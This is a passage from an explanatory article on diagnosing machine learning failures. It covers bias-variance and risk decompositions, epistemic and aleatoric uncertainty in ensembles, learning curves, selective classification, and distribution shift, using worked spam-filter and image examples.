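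For error rates, Brown and Ali recommend a substitute from James (2003). The bias-effect is the risk of the majority vote minus the Bayes risk, and the variance-effect is the average risk of the trained models minus the risk of the majority vote. The two always add up to the average risk minus the Bayes risk, but the variance-effect can be negative. For the legitimate message above, the bias-effect is 1 and the variance-effect is −0.4. If a classifier returns probabilities, an engineer can also split its squared or log loss and report the error rate separately.

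### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers who want models to report how sure they are distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. Whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails depends on chance, but someone unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" could look it up in a dictionary.

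Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the uncertainty in a prediction to the same three models used in the error split:

| Source | Corresponding part of the error | Hüllermeier and Waegeman's term | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input doesn't determine the answer | Bayes error | Aleatoric uncertainty | Aleatoric |
| The best-in-class model may differ from the best possible one | Approximation error | Model uncertainty | Epistemic |
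| The trained model may differ from the best-in-class one | Estimation error | Approximation uncertainty | Epistemic |

The terms clash, since their "approximation uncertainty" corresponds to estimation error.

The parts of the error are averages over all inputs, whereas an uncertainty concerns a single prediction whose correct answer nobody knows yet. A patient, for example, cares more about the reliability of her own test result than about the test's average accuracy. Uncertainty also differs from error because a model can be very unsure about a prediction that turns out to be right.

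An informative extra input reduces aleatoric uncertainty, just as it lowers the Bayes error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that it usually increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data.

For neural networks, Hüllermeier and Waegeman assume that model uncertainty practically vanishes because the class is so flexible. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, agree that the approximation error practically vanishes, but argue that this assumption overlooks estimation bias. Regularisation and limited data can pull every trained network away from the truth in the same direction, even when the class contains the true function. They count five sources of epistemic uncertainty: approximation error, estimation bias, the choice of training set, the randomness of training, and distribution shift.

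Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample. A coin toss sets a hidden switch to 0 or 1. Every training example comes from region A, where each label is a separate coin toss unrelated to the switch. The model has to predict a label in region B, where every label equals the switch. The uncertainty about that label is epistemic, since anyone who knew the switch could predict it perfectly. No number of examples from region A would reduce it, but one example from region B would remove it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from the kind that only a different source of data can reduce.

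### What the spread of an ensemble shows

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is a deep ensemble. An engineer trains the same network several times on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and averages the predictions. The variance between the networks' predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If each network also predicts how noisy the outcome is, the average of the predicted noise levels is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

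For squared error, the spread instead equals exactly how much lower the ensemble's error is than the average error of its members. Suppose two members predict 4 and 6, so the ensemble predicts 5 and the spread is 1. If the outcome is 5, the members' squared errors average 1 and the ensemble's is 0. If the outcome is 10, the members' average 26 and the ensemble's is 25. The spread is 1 in both cases, although the ensemble's prediction is exactly right in the first and off by 5 in the second. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasts, uses the same identity for the Brier score, the squared error of predicted probabilities.

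An error that all members share therefore doesn't appear in the spread. In the delivery example, members that minimise the training error on the same large sample would choose the same rule, so their predictions would agree completely and still be an hour off in medium traffic.

Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, state a general limit of ensembles trained on one dataset. The variance in the bias-variance split consists of variance between training runs on the same dataset and variance between datasets. Such an ensemble measures only the variance between runs, so on average its spread is at most the full variance, and it contains none of the bias.

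Jiménez and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a curve that was hard to learn but almost free of noise on the left, and easy to learn but noisy on the right. On the left, regularisation kept the networks from learning the curve. They all made similar mistakes, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were clearly wrong. Jiménez and colleagues then drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each to measure the variance from both sources. The spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble was smaller than even this variance, which leaves out the bias. All the other methods they tried also underestimated this variance, including ensembles that train each member on a different random resample of the data.

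The ensemble also overestimated the noise on the left. When a network predicts both an average outcome μ and a variance, its expected loss for a given μ is lowest when the variance equals the mean squared error around μ, which is the noise variance plus the squared distance between μ and the true average. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and μ is off by 0.5, the ideal predicted variance is 0.26. The ensemble would then count all 0.26 as irreducible, although 0.25 of it comes from the network's error in μ, and an engineer might give up on a task that a better model could solve.

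The noise estimate can also be too low. Tolloso and colleagues predicted the energies of molecules, which a fixed calculation determines exactly, so the labels had no noise. They pretrained networks on approximate energies and then trained them further on 5,000 accurate ones. During this further training, the networks' error on their training examples kept shrinking, and so did their predicted noise. On unfamiliar kinds of molecules and on high-energy configurations, the predicted noise fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the actual squared error.

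More training can make the spread a worse guide. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of the hidden-switch problem, in which labels in region B matched the switch 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end because all eight networks had converged on predicting 50%. That was the best available prediction, but the networks agreed on it even though the switch was still unknown.

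Young also studied linear models with more weights than examples, where the training data don't determine the weights. Doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the models' spread, even though the models have learned the same things from the data.

Making the members more independent only partly helps. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts a robot's movements, compared an ensemble whose members shared most of their network with one whose members were fully separate, and found that separate members halved the overconfidence. But at 100 steps ahead, intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time.

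Even different models can share errors. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to simulate how people in different countries would answer survey questions, and found that 58% of the error variance was common to all the models. About two thirds of that shared error was the same in every country. That part would cancel out in a comparison of two countries, which may be why disagreement between the models was a better guide to mistakes in comparisons than in estimates for single countries. For comparisons, the models disagreed more about an invalid estimate than a valid one 87% of the time. But discarding the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement only lowered the share of invalid ones from 63.7% to 54.8%.

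The spread can still help an engineer choose which examples to label. Tolloso and colleagues used their ensembles to pick 500 new high-energy configurations out of 2,500. Picking the most uncertain ones reduced the error more than picking at random, whether they measured uncertainty by the spread, the predicted noise or the sum of the two. This works as long as the uncertainty tends to be higher where the error is higher, even if its size is wrong.

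Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data. If the predictions of separately trained models vary widely, they depend on the randomness of training, and averaging several models will help. Models that agree closely can still have a large approximation error or estimation bias, and an error they all share can be found only by comparing their predictions with correct answers.

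## How do you find out which part is causing a failure?

An engineer whose model fails usually has three numbers: the training error, the error on held-out validation data, and a reference level that stands in for the Bayes error. These aren't enough to compute the approximation and estimation errors, because both depend on the risk of the best-in-class model, which is unknown. Ng instead uses the differences between the three numbers. He calls training error minus the reference level "avoidable bias", and he calls the generalization gap, which is validation error minus training error, variance. He notes in a footnote that statisticians define bias differently, and that a more exact name would be "error we attribute to bias".

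### How the measurements relate to the parts

Suppose training returns the exact empirical risk minimiser, f_emp. It has the lowest training error in the class, so on any training set

R_emp(f_emp) ≤ R_emp(f_class)

Now average both sides over all training sets of a given size. The best-in-class model doesn't depend on the sample, so its average training error equals its true risk, R(f_class). No member of the class has a lower true risk than that, f_emp included. Therefore

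E[R_emp(f_emp)] ≤ R(f_class) ≤ E[R(f_emp)]

On average, the best-in-class risk lies between the training error and the true risk of the trained model. Subtracting the left-hand side from the right-hand side gives

average generalization gap = average estimation error + (R(f_class) − E[R_emp(f_emp)])

The bracket is never negative, so on average the gap is at least as large as the estimation error. It can be much larger. *Understanding Machine Learning* has an example in which the best member of a class misclassifies 25% of cases, but the class is rich enough to fit any labels on a small training set, so the training error is zero. If the validation error is 40%, the gap is 40 points but the estimation error is only 15. The other 25 points are the error of the class's best member, which can't be detected from the training error.

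The left-hand inequality can fail for a single training set. If the toy spam filter's 20 messages happened to include many odd ones, the best rule might have a training error of 30% and a true risk of 26%. The gap would then be −4 points even though the estimation error is zero. Large samples make such a big discrepancy unlikely. If an exact minimiser has a training error of 15% on 10,000 examples, the best-in-class model's training error must be at least as high, so by Hoeffding's inequality its true risk is above 13.8% with 95% confidence. A high training error is therefore strong evidence against the class, as long as training found the minimum, while a low training error is weak evidence in its favour.

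A penalty on large weights loosens the left-hand inequality, so that the average training error is at most R(f_class) plus the penalty on f_class's weights. A heavy penalty can therefore produce a high training error even when the class contains an excellent model.

### Three classifiers with the same validation error

Classifiers A, B and C each misclassify 16% of their validation examples. The last two rows of this table come from applying the inequality, assuming each measured error equals its average, the reference level equals the Bayes error, and training found the minimum.

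| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference level | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Training error | 15% | 3% | 15% |
| Validation error | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Avoidable bias (points) | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalization gap (points) | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Possible approximation error (points) | 13 to 14 | 1 to 14 | 1 to 2 |
| Possible estimation error (points) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 13 | 0 to 1 |

Classifier A does badly even on its training examples, and more data would improve it by at most about one point. Ng recommends a larger model, input features designed around the model's mistakes, less regularisation, or a different architecture. To find useful features, Ng reads or listens to about 100 of the training examples the model gets wrong and counts the kinds of mistake. If three quarters of a speech recogniser's mistakes are on recordings with loud background noise, the noise is the problem to work on, provided a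 person can make out the words.

Classifier B has a training error only slightly above the reference level but fails on new cases. The standard remedy is more data. If that is too expensive, Ng suggests stronger regularisation, early stopping or fewer input features. *Understanding Machine Learning* also lists a smaller hypothesis class, whereas Ng would rather keep the large model and regularise it. These two remedies are similar, since a penalty on the weights acts much like a smaller class. B's diagnosis is the least certain of the three, because the inequality allows an approximation error of up to 14 points. If the approximation error is that large, more data would not help much.

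Classifier C has the same numbers as the speech recogniser described at the start, so improving the model can lower its error by at most two points. The engineer can look for more informative inputs or cleaner labels, or decide that 16% error is good enough.

Only the reference level separates A from C, and its accuracy matters most when the model is already good. In the lecture *Understanding human level performance*, Ng considers a classifier with 0.7% training error and 0.8% validation error. If the reference level is 0.5%, the avoidable bias is 0.2 points, twice the gap between training and validation error, so the engineer should work on fitting the training set better. If the reference level is 0.7%, the avoidable bias seems to be zero and the engineer might not try to improve the fit. For a system with 40% error, Ng thinks it hardly matters whether the reference comes from a junior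 or an experienced doctor.

Even when a model beats people overall, human error may still be a usable reference level on part of the data. Ng's example is a speech recogniser with an 8% error on recordings where people err 10% of the time. If people are better at transcribing very fast speech, the engineer can measure the avoidable bias on fast speech alone.

### Noise in the measurements

Classifier A's one-point gap, like the cat detector's, is too small to measure reliably. With 500 validation examples, the standard error of a 16% error rate is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. B's gap is about eight standard errors, which is too large for noise to change the diagnosis.

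The noise is a bigger problem when the engineer tries a remedy and wants to know if it worked. The difference between two separate measurements on 500 examples each would have a standard error of 2.3 points, so a real one-point gain would be too small to detect reliably. Testing both versions on the same 500 examples is better, because only the examples that exactly one version gets right affect the difference. If those are 5% of the examples, the standard error of the difference falls to about one point, which is still too large to detect a one-point gain reliably.

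More training data doesn't reduce this noise. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, list four sources of randomness in a model's measured performance: chance in the outcomes, the choice of training sample, random steps during training, and the choice of validation sample. A larger training sample reduces the variation from the choice of training sample, and averaging several training runs partly removes the variation from random steps. Only a larger validation set makes the measurement more precise.

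The count that matters is the number of independent cases. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which amount to 30 independent cases for a model that will be used on new people. If segments from one person fall on both sides of the split, the model can recognise the person, and the validation error comes out too low. A classifier like B might then show a gap of two points. Repeating the split many times gives a stable result that is still wrong.

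Holding out half the data tends to overstate the final model's error, because a model trained on half the examples will usually be worse than the final model, which trains on all of them.

### Symptoms, tests and remedies

Before any diagnosis, it's worth checking that the tuning covered a sensible range. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fit polynomials to data for which degree 3 works best. An engineer who tried only degrees 1, 10 and 20 would get a poor model and might blame the data.

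| Symptom | Next test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training error far above the reference level | Fit a handful of examples | If that fails, find the bug |
| Same, but the handful fits | Try a larger model; train longer or differently | If the larger model fits better, use it, add features or regularise less. If only the changed training helps, keep the class and change the optimizer |
| A larger model has a higher training error than a smaller one it contains | Start the larger model from the smaller one's weights | Make the model easier to train |
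| Training error near the reference level, validation error far above it | Plot a learning curve | If it is falling, get more data. If it is flat, regularise, or change the class or features |
| Both differences large | Run the training-error tests first | Usually both kinds of remedy |
| Both differences small, error still too high | Re-measure the reference level | Better inputs, cleaner labels, or a lower target |
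| Training error below the reference level | Check the reference level on the same labels | If it is right, the model has memorised noise: regularise or add data |

All of this assumes that training and validation examples come from the same source. If they don't, the gap between training and validation error includes both estimation error and the effect of the different sources, and the engineer needs an extra validation set to separate the two.

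### Fitting a handful of examples

The quickest test is to check whether the model can fit a very small dataset. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy trains on a single batch of a few examples, as few as two, and enlarges the network until it reaches the lowest achievable loss, normally close to zero. If the loss stays higher, Karpathy concludes that there is a bug and fixes it before continuing.

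If a model can't memorise two examples, the fault is in the training code. Any reasonably flexible network can memorise that many, so the model class isn't too small, and the test doesn't require the model to generalise, so estimation error isn't the cause. The labels may not line up with the inputs, for example, or the loss may have the wrong sign. The exception is a batch containing two identical inputs with different labels, for which no model can reach zero loss.

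Karpathy also trains a version of the model with every input set to zero, which should do worse than the version trained on the real inputs. If it doesn't, the other version has learned nothing from the real inputs, whatever its error rate.

### Is the class too small, or did training fail?

A network can pass the small test and still train poorly on the full data. Avoidable bias doesn't reveal this, because it combines the error left by the optimizer with the approximation error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that for convex losses, an engineer can check mathematically whether the optimizer has reached the minimum. No such check exists for neural networks. Instead, the engineer can train for longer, change the step size or start from several random sets of weights. If any of these lowers the training error, the first run hadn't found the best weights.

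A well-known example comes from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks, which simply stack layers, on CIFAR-10's small photographs. A 56-layer network had a higher test error than a 20-layer one. Its training error was also higher, so overfitting a large class to too little data can't explain the result. The same happened when they compared a 34-layer network with an 18-layer one on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories.

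The deeper class could not be too small either. If you add 16 layers to the trained 18-layer network, and they pass their input through unchanged, you get a 34-layer network with the same predictions and therefore the same training error. So a 34-layer network can reach a training error at least as low as the 18-layer network's. The 34-layer network that was actually trained had a higher training error throughout training, so the optimizer failed to find weights that would have matched the 18-layer network.

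Kaiming He and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they did not shrink to nothing on their way back through the layers, which ruled out one common explanation. They guessed that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but left the cause open.

Their remedy was to make the do-nothing solution easy to find. They added shortcuts that carry the input of every two layers around them and add it to their output, so that the layers only have to learn the difference between the two. If the best thing for the layers to do is nothing, the optimizer just pushes their weights towards zero. The shortcuts had no weights of their own, so the number of parameters didn't change. These are the validation errors on ImageNet:

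| | Plain | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Adding layers now helped, and the 34-layer network improved by 3.5 points. An engineer who saw only the plain network's high training error would have followed the usual advice for avoidable bias and added layers, even though adding layers had made the error worse.

To help find the cause of a failure, you can compare the model with a larger one that contains it. The larger model should fit the training set at least as well. If it fits worse, the problem is in how it was trained. If it fits better, the smaller model class was probably too small, although a larger network may also be easier to train.

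### Learning curves

The most useful test for classifier B is to plot a learning curve. The engineer trains separate copies of the model on increasing amounts of data and plots their training and validation error against the amount of data.

With an exact minimiser, the average training error can't fall as the sample grows. A model's training error on n + 1 examples is the average of its errors on the n + 1 subsets that leave out one example. Each subset's own minimiser does at least as well on it, so the lowest error on n + 1 examples is at least the average of the lowest errors on n. By the inequality above, the training curve also stays below the best-in-class risk on average. If the training error is above the target, more data won't bring the model's error down to the target. For a class with a finite VC dimension, both curves approach the best-in-class risk, one from below and one from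 above, so the engineer can read off a rough range for it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David plot validation error against the number of training examples to separate two cases that both have a training error of zero. In the first, the class is bad, but the sample is so small that the class can fit any labels. The validation error then stays near one half however many of the available examples are used. In the second, the class contains a perfect model and there are more than enough examples for it, so the validation error starts flat and then falls. A falling curve is a good reason to collect more data, but a flat one is ambiguous because the error might start to fall just past the last point. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest trying a smaller class first if data are expensive.

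Ng suggests plotting learning curves at unevenly spaced training set sizes, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000, which show the trend with less computation than evenly spaced ones. If the points at the small sizes are too noisy, the engineer can average the results over three to ten random subsets of each size.

How far can one extrapolate? Rosenberg's depth-8 trees, fitted to the made-up square of orange and blue points, had an error of 16.2% with 1,024 examples and 14.6% with 2,048. Two simple curves pass exactly through both points:

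| Assumed curve | Predicted error with 8,192 examples | Predicted error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| a + b/√n | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| a + b/n | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| Actual value | 12.1% | 10.2% |

The square-root curve came closer, but the two measurements give no reason to prefer it. An engineer with a target of 11% would have collected more data if they had assumed one curve and given up if they had assumed the other. The measurements were also uncertain by 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points, which is large compared with the 1.6-point difference between them.

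Theory helps a little in choosing the curve. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), excess risk usually falls as a power of the sample size. It falls exponentially only under strong conditions, such as classes with a clear margin between them or a learner that picks its own examples. Suppose a program can answer a kind of customer request once it has seen one example of it. With 100 equally common kinds, 37% of requests are still unfamiliar after 100 examples, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300. Each further hundred examples removes the same share of what is left, so the decline is exponential. Suppose instead that the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth, and so on without end. After n examples the program has met roughly the √n most common kinds, and the unfamiliar share shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Ten times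 as many examples cut it by a factor of about three.

Learning curves can have irregular shapes. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the literature and concluded that no single formula fits all of them. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets, nearly all of them tabular. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning the error rose at some point as data were added or the curve broke the pattern of diminishing returns. They counted a violation only when a strict statistical test confirmed it, so the true share may be higher.

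Curves were ill-behaved in 1.5% of cases for decision trees and 3% for random forests, but in 27.9% for small neural networks and 58.1% for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. Some errors rose and then fell again, while others rose and never recovered. Rescaling the input features rarely fixed the problem. Ng's remark that more data "can't hurt" is therefore too strong, though it holds most of the time. Yan and colleagues also found ill-behaved curves much harder to extrapolate, which is a reason to trust a forecast for a random forest more than one for a neural network.

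A learning curve shows average performance across training samples, but a hospital that builds a model will train it on one sample, and that model may perform worse than the average. Shamsutdinova and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to choose a sample size. The first is to collect enough data that models of this kind reach the target on average. The second, which they call assurance, is to collect enough that, say, 80% of them reach it. Assurance requires more data, particularly for methods such as deep networks, whose results vary a lot from sample to sample. They also report that extrapolations from pilot data have had mixed accuracy.

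### Measuring four components in vision models

Two studies have gone beyond comparing two differences to diagnose failures. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, examined 169 image models that learn in two stages. First, an encoder learns from unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers. Then a simple linear classifier, called a probe, learns from labelled images to predict the category from those numbers.

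Either stage can fail, so they used four components instead of two. Each is the rise in error from one measurement to the next:

| Measurement on ImageNet | Component that the rise measures |
|---|---|
| Training error of an ordinary supervised network with the same architecture | Approximation error (the rise from zero) |
| Training error of the probe on the self-supervised encoder | Usability: the encoder's numbers don't separate the categories |
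| Probe's error on images that it hasn't seen but the encoder has | Probe generalization |
| Error on images that neither has seen | Encoder generalization |

None of this requires training another self-supervised encoder, which would take a great deal of compute. The estimate of the approximation error is probably too low because it relies on a training error, and the inequality above shows that training errors tend to be lower than the best error a class can reach on new cases. Dubois and colleagues found the approximation error negligible. In their main analysis, they also assume that the Bayes error is zero.

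Poor usability was the largest source of error in the early models, but usability improved steadily from 2016 to 2019. Since then, the largest source has been the probe's poor generalization. Improving one tends to worsen the other, because a longer list of numbers from the encoder makes the categories easier to separate but also makes the probe more likely to overfit. One encoder with good usability reached 76% accuracy when the probe could learn from all the labels, while another with better probe generalization reached 74%. With three labelled images per category, the first reached 37% and the second 63%.

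If the probe overfits when labels are scarce, a shorter list should help, and an engineer can take one from the same encoder without retraining it. With three labelled images per category, cutting one model's list from 1,536 numbers to 384 raised its accuracy from 49.6% to 57.9%. A much larger model gained less, from 63.7% to 65.5%. With all the labels, the first model's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 77.0% after the cut.

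The evidence about other design choices is weaker. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the 169 encoders themselves, and models from different laboratories differ in many ways at once, so they make no causal claims. Their method also requires the encoder to have been trained on the images used to train the probe, which rules out many practical uses.

### Why a classifier abstains on the wrong cases

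*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Suppose a classifier is right 84% of the time. If its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 84% of cases without error, or 90% of cases with 93% accuracy (84/90). Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, and Rabanser and Papernot try to explain the gap.

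"What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?" studies classifiers that can abstain when unsure. It bounds the gap between such a classifier and an ideal one of equal accuracy, which would abstain on its wrong answers first, by a sum of five terms: Bayes error, approximation error, ranking error, noise from a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and shifted data. Ranking error, which is not in the standard decomposition, arises when the classifier is more confident in some of its wrong answers than in some of its right ones, so it may abstain on cases it would have got right and answer ones it gets wrong.

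The bound has a flaw as stated. Its approximation term compares the probability that the classifier is right with the probability that the label is 1. If the classifier always answers 1, these probabilities are equal and the term is zero, however often the answer is wrong. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of having label 1. The classifier is then right 40% of the time, so the ideal is to answer 40% of cases without error. The classifier's gap from that ideal is 60 points. The Bayes term is 40 points and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, so their sum is 20 points less than the gap. Comparing the classifier with the best possible answer for each input would repair the bound.

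The experiments don't depend on that formula, because they change one ingredient at a time and measure the gap. Noisier labels, weaker models and shifted test data each widened it. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy, divides all of a network's raw scores by a constant so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The most useful result is that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made the confidence more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged, because it hardly changes how the cases rank by confidence. If two answers go from 90% and 80% confidence to 70% and 60%, the classifier still abstains on the second one first.

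Averaging five separately trained networks does reorder the cases, and it reduced the gap more than any other method Rabanser and Papernot compared. An engineer who had diagnosed poor ranking would have been right to choose it over temperature scaling. Larger networks also narrowed the gap, but Rabanser and Papernot caution that extra capacity often improves approximation and ranking together, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the gain.

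## What if the fault lies in the data?

All the tests so far assume that a model is trained and used on data from the same distribution, P. If it is used on a different distribution, Q, more training examples from P only bring its training error closer to its error on P, which may differ from its error on Q.

Suppose a company installs the toy spam filter at a second office. Each kind of message is as likely to be spam as before, but newsletters make up a much larger share of the mail.

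| Links in the message | Share of mail, first office | Share of mail, second office | Share of these that are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| One to three | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Four or more | 20% | 60% | 40% |

With unlimited mail from the first office, training would produce the rule "mark messages with at least one link", which errs on 26% of messages there and 42% at the second office. The best threshold rule for the second office is "mark nothing", which errs on 34%, and the best possible rule errs on 30%. So the 42% consists of 30 percentage points of Bayes error, 4 of approximation error and 8 from training on the first office's mail instead of the second's.

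Write f_P and f_Q for the best-in-class models on P and Q. The excess risk on Q is then

R_Q(f_emp) − R_Q(f_Bayes) = [R_Q(f_emp) − R_Q(f_P)] + [R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_Q)] + [R_Q(f_Q) − R_Q(f_Bayes)]

The middle bracket is the new term, the extra risk caused by the shift. It is never negative, and more examples from P don't reduce it. The first bracket usually shrinks as the sample grows, but it can now be negative, because f_P has the lowest risk in the class on P and may not have the lowest on Q.

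The filter's error rose by 16 points after the move. Half of that rise is Bayes error, because the second office's mail is harder to sort by counting links. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes the same point with simulated data, where even a predictor that knows the new distribution exactly scores differently as the shift grows.

Only the mix of inputs changed here, which statisticians call covariate shift. The best possible rule is the same in both offices, so if the model class had contained that rule, a model trained on enough examples of each kind of message would have been close to the best possible in the second office too. If the second office's staff had asked for the newsletters that the first office's staff mark as spam, the relation between input and label would also have changed. This is called concept shift, and it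 can make the best rule for one office a bad rule for the other.

### A bound on the risk after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on Q. For every model f in the class, under the 0-1 loss,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

The distance d(P, Q) depends on the model class. Each pair of models in the class has a disagreement rate on inputs from P and one on inputs from Q. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d(P, Q). The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of risk on P and risk on Q that any single model in the class achieves.

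The proof takes three steps. Let f* be the model that achieves λ.

- On Q, the error of f is at most the error of f* plus the rate at which f and f* disagree.
- That rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on Q than on P.
- On P, the two models disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most R_P(f) + R_P(f*) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of f* forming λ.

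An engineer can estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell which of the two distributions an input came from. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. But λ can't be estimated without labels from both distributions, and the approach can work only if λ is small. If no single model does well on both distributions, a low error on P doesn't imply a low error on Q. Ng's example is predicting house prices from floor area in New York and Detroit, where the same area sells for very different prices. He would leave out the Detroit data or add the city as an input. Photographs of cats from the internet and from a phone app don't have this problem, because one rule can recognise cats in both.

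For a filter with 3% error on P, a ½d of 4 points and a λ of 3 points, the bound guarantees at most 10% error on Q. For the toy filter, the largest change in disagreement between the offices is 40 points and λ is 68, so the bound is 26 + 40 + 68 = 134%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. The Bayes errors of the two offices account for 52 of the 68 points in λ. The bound is therefore informative only when labels are nearly certain and the distance is small. A richer class makes the distance larger, since it has more pairs of models that could disagree.

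Even a few labelled examples from Q help. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the errors on the two samples, with a weight that depends on the distance between the distributions, the sample sizes and the complexity of the model class. When they classified the sentiment of texts, an intermediate weight worked better than training on either sample alone. For 200,000 internet photographs and 5,000 from an app, Ng similarly suggests weighting each internet photograph by 1/40 so that both sets count equally.

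### An extra held-out set

In Ng's example, a team building a cat detector has 10,000 labelled photographs from users of its app and 200,000 from the internet. If the team shuffled them together, about 95% of the validation photographs would come from the internet, and the team would tune the detector for those instead of for users' photographs. Ng instead puts 5,000 user photographs in the validation and test sets and trains on everything else.

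To separate estimation error from the effect of the shift, Ng holds out some photographs from the training mixture, which he calls the training dev set. These are new to the model but come from the distribution it trained on. In the following cases people make almost no errors:

| Training error | Error on held-out training mixture | Validation error (user photographs) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
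| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Shift |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Estimation error |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | Avoidable bias |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | Avoidable bias and shift |

The detector's error is 1% on its training photographs, 1.5% on new photographs from the same mixture, and 10% on the validation set. Another 200,000 internet photographs would do little to reduce the 8.5-point gap between the last two. Without the extra set, the rise from 1% to 10% would look like a case for more data.

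Some of those 8.5 points may still come from a harder task, as at the second office. Ng suggests also measuring how often people err on the user photographs and how often the model errs on those it trained on. If people also get 8% of the user photographs wrong, most of the 8.5 points are probably irreducible.

If the model is at fault, Ng recommends reviewing about 100 mistakes, as for avoidable bias, but using validation examples to find out how the two data sources differ. A speech recogniser might fail because most users talk in cars, while most training recordings have a quiet background. The team would then look for recordings made in cars. Ng warns that this may not be possible, and that there is no guaranteed remedy.

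### Which change caused the drop?

The extra set can show that a shift did damage, but it doesn't show whether the inputs or their relation to the labels changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in a model's loss into three parts. They can compare the relation between input and label only for inputs that occur in both places, so they define a shared distribution S. Its density is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the two places, so it is high only where both are. Write L_P(S) for the model's average loss on inputs from S with labels as they occur under P, and L_Q(S) for the same with labels as under Q. Then

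R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = [L_P(S) − R_P(f)] + [L_Q(S) − L_P(S)] + [R_Q(f) − L_Q(S)]

The first bracket is large if hard inputs that were already in the training data have become more common, and reweighting that data may then be enough. The middle bracket measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels. If it is large, the engineer needs new labelled examples from Q or new input variables. The last bracket is large if the model fails on inputs that were rare or absent in training, and the engineer should then collect examples of them.

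No one can draw samples from S directly, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which distribution an input came from, and give most weight to the inputs whose source is hard to predict. This takes some labelled examples from Q, but fewer than training a new model would.

For the toy filter, the brackets come to about 6, 0 and 10 points. The second is correctly zero because each kind of message is spam equally often in both offices. Reweighting the first office's messages to match the second office's mix would make training produce the rule "mark nothing" and lower the error from 42% to 34%. The other 8 points of the rise are extra Bayes error, which this method doesn't separate.

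Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census data, predicting whether a person has a job. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers.

| Training data | Used on | Main cause found | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61%, 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
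| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | Changed mix, partly of familiar inputs | Reweight the training data | 69%, 80% |

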